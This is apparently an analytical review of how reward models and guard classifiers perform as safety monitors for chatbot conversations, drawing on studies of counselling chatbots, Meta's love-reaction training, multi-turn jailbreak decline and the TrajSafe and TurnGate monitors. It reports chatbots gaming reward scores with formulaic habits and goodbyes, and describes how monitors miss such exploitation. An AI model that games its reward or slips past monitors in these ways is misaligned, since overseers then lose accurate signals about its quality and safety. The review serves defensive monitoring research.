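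The researchers tested the chatbot on MindEval, a benchmark in which it talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. An LLM judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, such as clinical competence and ethical conduct. The table compares training on the preference score alone with the researchers' method, which adds penalties. The last two columns are averages over the final quarter of training.

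| Training reward | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, end | Preference score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Preference score with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

Without penalties, the preference score rose throughout training, while the MindEval rating rose and then fell. An operator comparing the two finished chatbots by preference score would have picked the worse one.

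The chatbot had learned habits that the preference model rewarded. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It asked several questions at once, offered menus of options and restated at length what clients had just told it. When one client said that conversations with an old friend weren't the same any more, this chatbot replied with two paragraphs of interpretation, while the chatbot trained with penalties briefly agreed and asked what the client missed most.

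By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of replies had at least one of the habits the researchers identified, and the average reply had more than four. Most of these habits are harmless in a single reply and become faults only when repeated, so a monitor that scores each reply separately could miss them. They are also mainly faults of style. From the best checkpoint to the end of training, the rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the rating for ethical and professional conduct fell only from 4.13 to 3.98. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the score stopped reflecting quality than that it failed to reflect serious harm.

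Training on longer exchanges did not prevent this, even though the preference model then received the chatbot's earlier replies and could have penalised repetition. The researchers had the chatbot write up to four replies to a simulated client and used the mean preference score as the reward. As that score increased, the MindEval rating again rose and then fell, and the chatbot again learned to stack questions and offer options. An operator using the mean score to monitor those conversations would have seen an improvement while they were getting worse.

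Better training data didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs that favoured replies without the known habits to the original 30,000 or so, then retrained the preference model. A chatbot trained on the new score went through the same rise and fall, with mostly different habits. The two preference models had almost the same accuracy on test pairs, 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy didn't reveal that either was exploitable.

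### What the penalties achieved

The penalties work by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. It describes any new habit as a rule, and a smaller LLM judge then checks every reply against the current rules. The reward becomes

R = preference score − 0.5 × (number of rules broken)

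The system drops a rule when none of the checked replies break it any longer.

Penalties reduced the average number of habits per reply from more than four to fewer than two. The MindEval rating reached a higher peak and was also higher at the end of training. Penalties also helped in the multi-turn experiment and with the retrained preference model. In a test on creative writing, training on the score alone led the chatbot to put the word "galactic" in almost every story. Penalties improved the final ratings in that test too.

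GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it could have favoured replies that followed its own rules. Two other LLM judges rated the same conversations and also scored the chatbot trained with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end. This makes bias in GLM 5.2's judging a less likely explanation, although GLM 5.2 still played the patients in those conversations.

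The method would be much less suitable for rare harms, because it can penalise a habit only after it appears in at least two of the 16 conversations in a sample. A fault that occurs in one reply in 1,000 would appear in only about 3% of samples of 32 replies, and almost never twice in the same sample.

### Learning from deployed users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also describes how Meta trained chatbots with a model that predicts "love" reactions, which users give to only about 0.1% of messages. Because users seldom react this way to refusals, the model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, and filtering its training data did little to fix this. The developers relied on their safety reward model, trained on replies to adversarial prompts, to counteract the bias.

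Three versions of a chatbot were trained with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for the love score. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. The figures for love reactions and "bye" come from the main results, and those for helpfulness and safety come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| Weight on love score | Change in love reactions | Replies with "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
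|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.7% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Training on the love score had some success, since love reactions did increase. But the chatbots also learned to game the score. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a love reaction, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. The two chatbots trained on the love score asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one that gave the score the higher weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn when a user's messages were unclear.

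The separate safety model didn't fully prevent the increase in violations, although the increase was small. Its score was part of the training reward, so it couldn't serve as an independent check afterwards.

Before any chatbot had trained on the love score, it forecast users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions, its average correlated at 0.95 with the change in reactions, and the developers recommend using it with other checks to block bad releases. In the two versions trained on it, the average score rose by about 18% and 33%, while actual reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The selection effect would produce a gap in this direction, but the scores came from different prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase in reactions runs from about 1% to 19%.

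Even a score that perfectly predicted love reactions would be a poor safety monitor, because what users enjoy isn't always good for them, as the GPT-4o rollback suggested.

### When small changes reverse a preference

A chatbot may not need to write very unusual replies to exploit a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied cases in which a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, then reverses its preference after changes that keep the meaning the same, such as rewording or added phrases about a reply's safety. The researchers also tested a model with deliberately corrupted training data. They found reversals in all four models, including one with specific safety training.

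Such reversals are hard to detect from a reward model's raw activations, where many signals overlap. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Most features are inactive for any given text, and single features are often easier to interpret than raw activations. For each pair of replies, the researchers calculated how much each feature differed between the two. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to recognise pairs whose wording had reversed the preference.

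On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier using raw activations identified reworded pairs with 51% to 56% accuracy, close to chance. With the sparse features, accuracy rose to 92% to 95%. This suggests the reward model's activations contain information useful for monitoring that its score does not capture.

An operator would have to modify the detector before using it on deployed conversations. It compares two replies, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of change and each dataset. They also deliberately looked for reversals, so the results don't measure how often ordinary writing causes them or how many false alarms the detector would raise when reversals are rare.

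A second method is closer to what monitoring requires, because it uses the sparse features to correct the score of a single reply. On the harmlessness data, it restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of pairs with added phrases, but only 21% to 65% of reworded pairs. Rewording is harder to correct because it spreads its effects over many words. A chatbot also rewords its replies constantly during training, when it tries different ways of answering the same message.

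### How independent can a monitor be?

The example with 16 replies illustrates how much it matters that a second monitor makes different errors from the training score. Suppose the second monitor is exactly as accurate as the training score and uses the same threshold of −1. The table shows the share of harmful replies each monitor would catch.

| Monitor | Before selection | After best-of-16 sampling |
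|---|---|---|
| Training score | 68% | almost 0% |
| Second score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 68% | about 10% |
| Second score, independent errors | 68% | about 60% |

All three monitors look the same in a test on ordinary replies, but after selection, a moderate correlation between the errors removes most of the second monitor's value. Even the independent monitor would raise many false alarms, flagging about 4% of all replies when only 0.2% were harmful. These figures come from a simple model, and the correlation between real reward models' errors will vary with the models and the harm.

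A shared base model is one source of correlation between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues compared 25 reward models that performed similarly on familiar data but disagreed more on unfamiliar data. Models that started from the same pretraining run agreed with one another more than models from different runs. They also tended to overrate the replies that other models from the same run ranked highest. Two monitors trained from the same base model with different random seeds are therefore only weakly independent.

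This also limits ensembles. If k models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors of equal variance reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

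Ensembles that use less computation may lose some of this benefit. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews such methods, describes ensembles whose members share one base model and differ only in their scoring layers. Earlier researchers had found that ensembles resist exploitation better when each member also has its own small adjustments inside the base model. Neither kind of ensemble can serve as an independent monitor if it was used in training, so an operator would need to keep at least one reward model out of training.

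Reward models trained on the same data can share errors even when their base models differ. If annotators favour agreement with the user, every model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Adding new data may change which errors a model makes without removing the shared ones. About two-thirds of the retrained counselling model's training pairs came from the original set, and a chatbot still found ways to exploit the retrained model.

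A separately trained monitor should therefore have a different base model and different labels where possible. Giving it a different task may also help. GLM 5.2 could identify habits that the counselling preference model rewarded, probably in part because it was told to look for faults rather than give an overall preference. But penalties based on its findings became part of the reward, so training then also rewarded the chatbot for avoiding detection by GLM 5.2.

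A monitor can lose its independence even if developers never add its score to the reward. If they train 16 versions of a chatbot and release the one that the monitor rates safest, they are also selecting for the monitor's errors. The same happens if they repeatedly adjust a chatbot until the monitor stops flagging it. A monitor used only for final checks will stay informative longer than one used after every change.

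Human labels kept out of training are the most direct way to check whether the score overrates harmful conversations. The labels should come from recent conversations with the current chatbot, since an old test set won't contain the habits it has learned since. Reviewers should also read a random sample of high-scoring conversations, because they will rarely find overrated harm if they read only the lowest-scoring ones. Finding no harm in a random sample of 300 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of high-scoring conversations are harmful, provided the reviewers can recognise the harm.

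Those reviewers can share the original annotators' blind spots, so collecting more preferences may not help. Clinicians could judge whether the advice in a counselling conversation was safe, rather than which reply they preferred, and reviewers could check factual claims against a reliable source. Such labels cost more than preferences, but a few hundred of them can reveal errors that another 30,000 comparisons might repeat.

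## How do reward models compare with other monitors of deployed conversations?

No published study appears to have directly compared reward models with other monitors on long conversations. Such a study would flag harmful conversations using a threshold on an ordinary reward model's scores, and test guard classifiers on the same data. The closest evidence favours monitors trained on labels of harm over those trained only on which of two replies people prefer. Reward scores are still useful for some comparisons that don't need a fixed threshold.

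Two papers turn reward scores into safety labels, but not for long conversations. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) counts a reply to a single prompt as harmful if its reward score is below −3. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing that harmful replies scored below −4 and harmless ones between about −2 and 1. They then used it to grade the same chatbots' replies, so the test can't show how well it would work on new ones. *AURA* (2025) also converts reward scores into safe and unsafe labels, but it judges single steps.

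### A reward model that reads the rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* comes closest to the missing comparison because its model is both a reward model and a guard classifier. The model reads a conversation, the latest reply and a written list of rules. Its score is

s = log(P(safe) / P(unsafe))

where the two probabilities are those it gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe". A score of 0 means that the two words are equally likely, and a score of 2.2 means that "safe" is nine times as likely.

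Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta trained the model on replies with absolute labels and on pairs. In most of the pairs, the conversation and reply are the same but the rules differ. To make these pairs, a language model listed specific violations within each type of harm, such as severed body parts under violence, and ranked them by severity. It then wrote some guidelines that ban only the worst violations and stricter ones that ban more of the list.

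Because the language model didn't always write what the researchers intended, they tested each pair of guidelines on real conversations. They kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter guideline would flag more than 95% of the conversations that the more lenient one flagged. They then used a Bradley–Terry penalty to train the reward model to score the same reply lower under the stricter guideline. An offset that depends only on the conversation would still cancel in these pairs, so the absolute labels, not the pairs, put scores from different turns on one scale.

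The researchers tested the model on DynaBench, a set of multi-turn conversations, each with its own rules. The model scores only the latest reply, so they ran it on every reply, each time with the conversation up to that point. They called a conversation unsafe if the model judged any reply unsafe. This is the minimum rule with a threshold, so its false positive rate will also rise with the length of the conversation.

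The table gives F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall. CoSApien is a smaller test with rules that the model hadn't seen in training. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model | DynaBench F1 | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model | 0.758 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.169 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.196 |
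| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.664 | 0.859 | 0.177 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.382 | 0.869 | 0.156 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.131 | 0.840 | 0.169 |

The configurable model did best on both tests. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general language model it is based on, scored within 0.024 of it on DynaBench without any safety training of this kind. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma did badly on DynaBench, probably because they had learned fixed policies, while DynaBench tests whether a reply breaks rules that an operator has just written. The researchers took some of the other models' DynaBench scores from an earlier paper, so the test conditions may have differed.

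An F1 of 0.758 could mean that precision and recall are both about 76%, or that they are 65% and 91%. The paper doesn't report a false positive rate on DynaBench, so an operator can't work out how many harmless conversations the model would flag. The base model was also limited to 8,192 tokens in this setup, so a 50-turn conversation of 15,000 tokens wouldn't fit even without the rules. The rules alone were often longer than the limit, so the researchers used a keyword search to select the 20 most relevant ones.

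The researchers removed two techniques from the training to find out which one helped: the strictness pairs of guidelines, and a technique in which a language model invents new rules that make a given reply safe or unsafe. With neither technique, the DynaBench score was 0.668. The strictness pairs raised it to 0.692, and the invented rules raised it to 0.758. The paper credits the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but on CoSApien they lowered the error only from 0.141 to 0.123, while the invented rules lowered it to 0.076. The strictness pairs mainly helped the model rank violations by severity.

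The model doesn't always follow its rules. It judged replies that broke one particular rule unsafe 84% of the time. When the researchers deleted the rule, it still did so about 72% of the time, and the figure fell to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. An operator who wanted to allow something would therefore have to permit it explicitly in the rules.

Guard classifiers, by contrast, were weak at ranking. On an existing preference dataset, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma identified the safer of two replies in only 59% of pairs, compared with 76% for the configurable model. As with Llama 2's safety model, being good at either ranking or detection doesn't necessarily mean being good at the other. The configurable model is evidence that one model can learn both, but only if its training data include both comparisons and labels.

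### Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate

Overall measures such as F1 and AUROC can make two monitors look alike when one is much more useful. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors that look for harmful intent in a language model's internal activations. One had an average AUROC of 0.982 and another 0.962, both close to perfect. But when each was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first caught 80% of the harmful prompts and the second caught 61%.

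A monitor should also catch harmful prompts that the chatbot wouldn't refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) proposes testing this by counting how many harmless prompts a chatbot refuses, then setting the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of them. If the monitor catches no more harmful prompts than the chatbot refuses, an operator could use the refusals as the alarm instead. Monitors that read internal activations did no better than refusals in this comparison.

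Monitors that read a chatbot's internal activations may still respond faster. *AERIC* (2026) presents one that runs while the chatbot is writing, with a threshold chosen to flag 10% of safe examples. On a set of harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of the answer 64% of the time, compared with 11% to 22% for three guard classifiers. With a different chatbot, its lead over the best guard narrowed to 47% versus 38%. The researchers caution that these tests contain only harmful requests, so they aren't balanced evidence of how well the monitor tells harmful from safe. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless replies would also raise far too many false alarms for most deployed chatbots.

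In these tests, all three papers measure detection on single prompts or answers. They are useful here mainly for their methods, because a fair comparison between a reward model and a guard classifier would also need to hold the false positive rate fixed and include the chatbot's own refusals as a baseline.

### Safety over 51 replies

Studies of long conversations have also used guard classifiers to judge replies. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often three chatbots replied safely when a user persistently pursued one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same chatbot played the user, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

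The researchers count each message as a step, so a depth of 101 means 51 replies. For shorter conversations of six replies, they had the chatbot and the user each write two versions of every message, explored every resulting branch, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Longer conversations would have produced too many branches, so they sampled 2,500 conversations for each chatbot and request. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 judged safe.

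| Chatbot | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened within six replies, but it continued long afterwards. These chatbots would have appeared almost entirely safe in a test that stopped at the first reply, and a test of six replies would have left out a further fall of 16 to 23 percentage points.

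Llama Guard 4 judged a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe. After about 15 to 20 turns, this share stayed near or above half, while the share of the chatbot's replies judged safe kept falling. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the earlier conversation affects the chatbot's replies as well as the latest message, perhaps because a chatbot that has already given in to the user tends to keep doing so. They add that a user can pursue a harmful aim through messages that look safe.

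The study doesn't claim that length alone causes the decline, because the number of turns, the repeated requests and the chatbot's earlier answers all change together. It tests only two requests, with a user who never gives up, so it also can't show how often ordinary long conversations become unsafe.

### When the judge drifts

The decline could also come partly from the judge. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly adversarial context may influence the judge's scores, since it sees the full conversation along with each reply. If Llama Guard 4 flags replies more readily as unsafe messages accumulate, it may label a harmless late reply unsafe. They mention comparing verdicts based on the full conversation with verdicts based on the current turn, but they report no figures for this comparison and leave human labels to future work.

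A rough calculation suggests how much judge error could matter. GPT-OSS-20B's measured share of safe replies to the medical request fell from 90% to 28%. Suppose the judge made no mistakes at first, but by the 51st reply it wrongly flagged 30% of safe replies while catching every unsafe one. The true share of safe replies would then be 40%, still a large decline. To explain the whole decline, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 69% of safe replies.

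Llama Guard 4 may also miss harmful content. On ordinary moderation benchmarks, Lek and colleagues report an average F1 of 75.8 out of 100 for Llama Guard 4, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard, another guard classifier. Llama Guard 4 was right on 93% of the items in a test of unnecessary refusals, so its lower F1 seems to come more from missing harm than from flagging harmless content. If it misses as much in long conversations, the chatbots were even less safe than the table shows.

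*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, offers some evidence that judges agree less about conversations than about single replies. WildGuard and an LLM judge gave the same verdict on 98.3% of 1,175 single-turn items (kappa = 0.65), but on 62.1% of 290 multi-turn items (kappa = 0.28). Factors other than conversation length could also explain the drop. In the multi-turn test, the researchers showed WildGuard the user's underlying harmful goal instead of the user's actual messages. Most of the disagreements also involved replies that partly complied with a request, which WildGuard counts as harmful.

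Drift can be hard to distinguish from correct use of context. The reply "yes, the larger one" is harmless by itself but may be dangerous after 40 turns about a weapon, so a judge that flags it only in context may be right. Researchers could separate the two by placing a plain refusal at different points in the same conversations. A refusal should be safe at turn 2 and at turn 50, so any increase in how often the judge flags it would be an error. The same test would work for a reward model, whose score for an appropriate refusal shouldn't fall below the alarm threshold just because the conversation is longer.

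### A monitor that steers the conversation

Some newer monitors learn from whole conversations instead of single replies. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces one called TrajSafe. Before the chatbot replies, TrajSafe reads the conversation, the user's latest message and its own earlier advice, but it isn't told whether the user's goal is harmful.

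At each turn, TrajSafe either does nothing or writes an instruction that the system adds to the chatbot's input. The instruction can be to find out what the user intends, limit the content of the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Because TrajSafe can respond to a doubtful request without ending the conversation, its false alarms do much less harm than those of a monitor that can only block.

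The monitor is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues trained it in two stages. First, it learned from simulated conversations how to use the available actions. The researchers chose interventions at random in these examples, so that it would see the rarer ones often enough. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the monitor tried several interventions at the same point in a conversation and learned from how each turned out. The reward for a conversation was

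R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

Here h is the conversation's harmfulness from 0 to 1, as scored by a guard classifier, and s measures whether the monitor intervened a suitable number of times. If the user's goal is harmful, s is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, then falls by 0.3 for each intervention after the second. If the goal is harmless, s is 1 for no interventions and at most 0.3 otherwise. A conversation with a harmful goal, a harmfulness of 0.2 and four interventions would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6.

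Guo and colleagues tested the system on 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios, with a language model playing the user. The next table shows the share of harmful scenarios in which the chatbot produced something harmful and the share of harmless ones in which it refused unnecessarily. The Llama Guard 4 figures are for the version that checked both the user's message and the reply, while gpt-oss-safeguard checked only the user's message.

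| Protection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% / 8.9% | 42.4% / 21.2% | 14.4% / 12.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.5% / 31.5% | 22.0% / 41.8% | 12.1% / 17.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.5% / 55.5% | 14.4% / 62.3% | 6.1% / 53.4% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% / 11.6% | 0.8% / 21.9% | 0.8% / 15.1% |

TrajSafe reduced harm the most and added the fewest refusals. Both of its training stages mattered. When TrajSafe had only the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B still produced something harmful in 40.9% of the harmful scenarios. On scenarios from a separate benchmark, the full system reduced harm from the same chatbot from 73.1% to 15.4%, while gpt-oss-safeguard reduced it to 32.7%.

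These figures measure what the chatbot did after the monitor intervened, so they aren't true positive rates. When a guard classifier flagged a message, the system only warned the chatbot, which could ignore the warning. A guard that blocked the reply might have prevented more harm with the same verdicts. Unlike the guards, TrajSafe had also been trained on scenarios from the same benchmark. WildGuard, itself a guard classifier, graded the harm, so the test misses any harm that all guard classifiers miss.

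The results are clearer on false alarms. TrajSafe intervened on 5% to 6% of turns in harmless conversations. At that rate, a 50-turn conversation would have two or three unnecessary interventions. It intervened more often on standard exam questions, including about 13% of those in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 68.7% to 68.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the errors the interventions caused were mostly in law and medicine. In one kind of error, the chatbot treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and advised seeing a specialist.

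TrajSafe also slows the chatbot down, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds per turn on average, though gpt-oss-safeguard slows it more, to 18.3 seconds. The benchmark's scenarios average about four steps, so the study covers conversations that develop over several turns but not the very long ones that Salmani and Lewis examined.

### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, ask the narrower question of when a conversation first gives a user enough information to do harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far and the chatbot's planned reply, then either allows the reply or blocks it and ends the conversation.

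Reading the reply before it is sent matters because the same question can lead to a vague answer or to the last detail a user needs for a harmful aim. A monitor that sees only the user's messages can only predict which it will be. A reward model also reads the reply, but ordinary preference data don't label the turn at which an answer completes a harmful aim.

Shen and colleagues created those labels for 8,000 simulated harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, using an automated check of whether the information so far was sufficient. They added 8,000 harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary. TurnGate, which has 4 billion parameters, first learned from these labels whether to allow or block each turn, with more weight on turns where a mistake would have serious consequences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking at the right turn and penalised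 it for blocking too early, missing the turn or interrupting a harmless conversation.

The table compares TurnGate with several alternatives on conversations held back from training. Early blocks stop a harmful conversation before it has become dangerous.

| Monitor | Harmful, missed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked at the right turn | Harmless, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |
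| TurnGate after the first stage | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
| Same base model, labels for whole conversations | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of these comparisons are difficult because the monitors raise false alarms at very different rates. Qwen3Guard is the easiest to compare with TurnGate because it interrupted nearly as many harmless conversations. It stopped only 21% of the harmful ones, while TurnGate stopped 82%. Llama Guard 3 almost never raised an alarm. Each message in these conversations looks acceptable, so a classifier that checks for replies that break a policy finds little to flag, even when it can read the full history.

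Reinforcement learning more than halved the share of missed conversations, though about two-thirds of the additional blocks came too early. Shen and colleagues count early blocks as partial failures because the user might still have been asking legitimate questions, but an operator might accept them in a conversation that really is harmful. The more serious problem is that TurnGate interrupted 16.6% of harmless conversations. The researchers deliberately made these similar to harmful ones. The rate for everyday conversations should be much lower, but they don't report it. If it were anywhere near 16.6%, false alarms would vastly outnumber correct ones wherever harm is rare.

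TurnGate was also less accurate on subjects it hadn't been trained on. It missed 50% of harmful conversations when trained on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, and 41% when trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry. It was also less reliable against a simulated user who adapted to its decisions. That user achieved 26% of harmful goals with one round of attempts and almost 68% with five, though TurnGate still did better than the other monitors in that test.

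Neither TrajSafe nor TurnGate addresses the slow harms that preference models tend to miss. Both are designed to detect users with harmful aims. A user who sincerely believes the neighbours are spying on them has no such aim, and there may be no single reply that completes the harm. The study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude suggests an LLM judge can at least estimate how common such cases are, but it didn't test the judge as an alarm.

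### What OpenAI says it runs

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

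The same post describes several layers of monitoring. Classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break. When OpenAI detects that a user is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. The company may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but at the time it didn't refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

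OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. In the post, OpenAI didn't say how many more harmless replies the new thresholds would block.

A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Switching models in response to an alarm is similar to TrajSafe's milder interventions, and a false alarm does the user little harm.

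In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to ChatGPT's default model. The results measure the chatbot's replies, not how well a monitor detects bad ones. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores on difficult test conversations, where 1 is perfect. Between the August and October versions, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance, from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.874 to 0.933 for self-harm intent. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations don't represent average use.

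OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, the rate of safe replies could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different levels of risk.

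The update also lets ChatGPT use warning signs from earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more for a monitor because a false note could make a user's harmless requests look suspicious in later conversations.

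To check for side effects, OpenAI compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. This suggests that the summaries don't harm everyday quality, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate, because ordinary chats would seldom trigger the system. The 2025 post on safeguards and the 2026 post on context describe classifiers, summaries and human reviewers, but neither mentions using a reward model's scores to monitor conversations.

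### Uses that remain for reward scores

Reward scores are easiest to justify for choosing which conversations people should read. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and reviewers can read 500. A random selection would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average. If the 500 lowest-scoring conversations contained 20 harmful ones, reviewers would find 40 times as many as with random selection, but would still miss 80. Ranking conversations this way doesn't require deciding what a score of −1 means, and a false alarm would take a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

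To compare a reward model with other monitors, an operator should have people label the lowest-scoring conversations and a random sample of the rest, without telling them which is which. The operator should count the harmful conversations found when reviewers read as many of the lowest-scoring ones as they have time for, then compare that count with what the same reviewers would find using a guard classifier, the chatbot's refusals or conversation length. This count is more useful than a measure such as AUROC, which can be similar for monitors that differ greatly on the conversations reviewers would read. Each conversation should be ranked only against others of similar length, because the lowest score in a conversation tends to fall as replies accumulate. The random sample is essential for detecting harms such as sycophancy, which may never score low enough to be reviewed otherwise.

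Reward scores are also suitable for comparing replies to the same conversation, because preference models learn to do this and the offsets cancel. When a guard classifier raises an alarm, an operator could generate a second reply and send whichever scores higher. The operator could also look for turns where a trusted chatbot's reply scores much higher than the one the user received.

Testing a reward model as a monitor requires pairs of replies to real conversations, with experts labelling which reply is safer. Many of the pairs should come from late turns, and some should pair a warm endorsement of a false belief with a correction, since reward models often score the endorsement higher. Pairs in which both replies are harmful need their own label, because even the better reply shouldn't reach the user. The test should also use a reward model that developers didn't use to train or select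 the chatbot.

Finally, scores can help developers track changes between versions of a chatbot. They can take a fixed set of conversations, have the old and new versions each write the next reply, and calculate the average of

r(x, y_new) − r(x, y_old)

The offset for each conversation cancels here too. It wouldn't cancel if each version held its own conversation with a user, because the conversations would diverge after the first reply and later scores would have different offsets. Developers who compare average scores from last month's conversations with this month's have the same problem, so a change in what users talk about could look like a change in safety.

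The average score can also improve while the worst replies get worse, so developers should examine the largest drops in score individually. People should label a sample of the replies whose scores changed most, in both directions, to check that the score still measures safety and not a new stylistic habit. Repeating the comparison with a reward model built from a different base model would catch some errors that only one of the models makes.

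The fixed set needs regular additions from recent conversations, because a new version can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model that works autonomously for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited, monitored use. The company's existing evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour. It paused access and built new tests from what it had observed.
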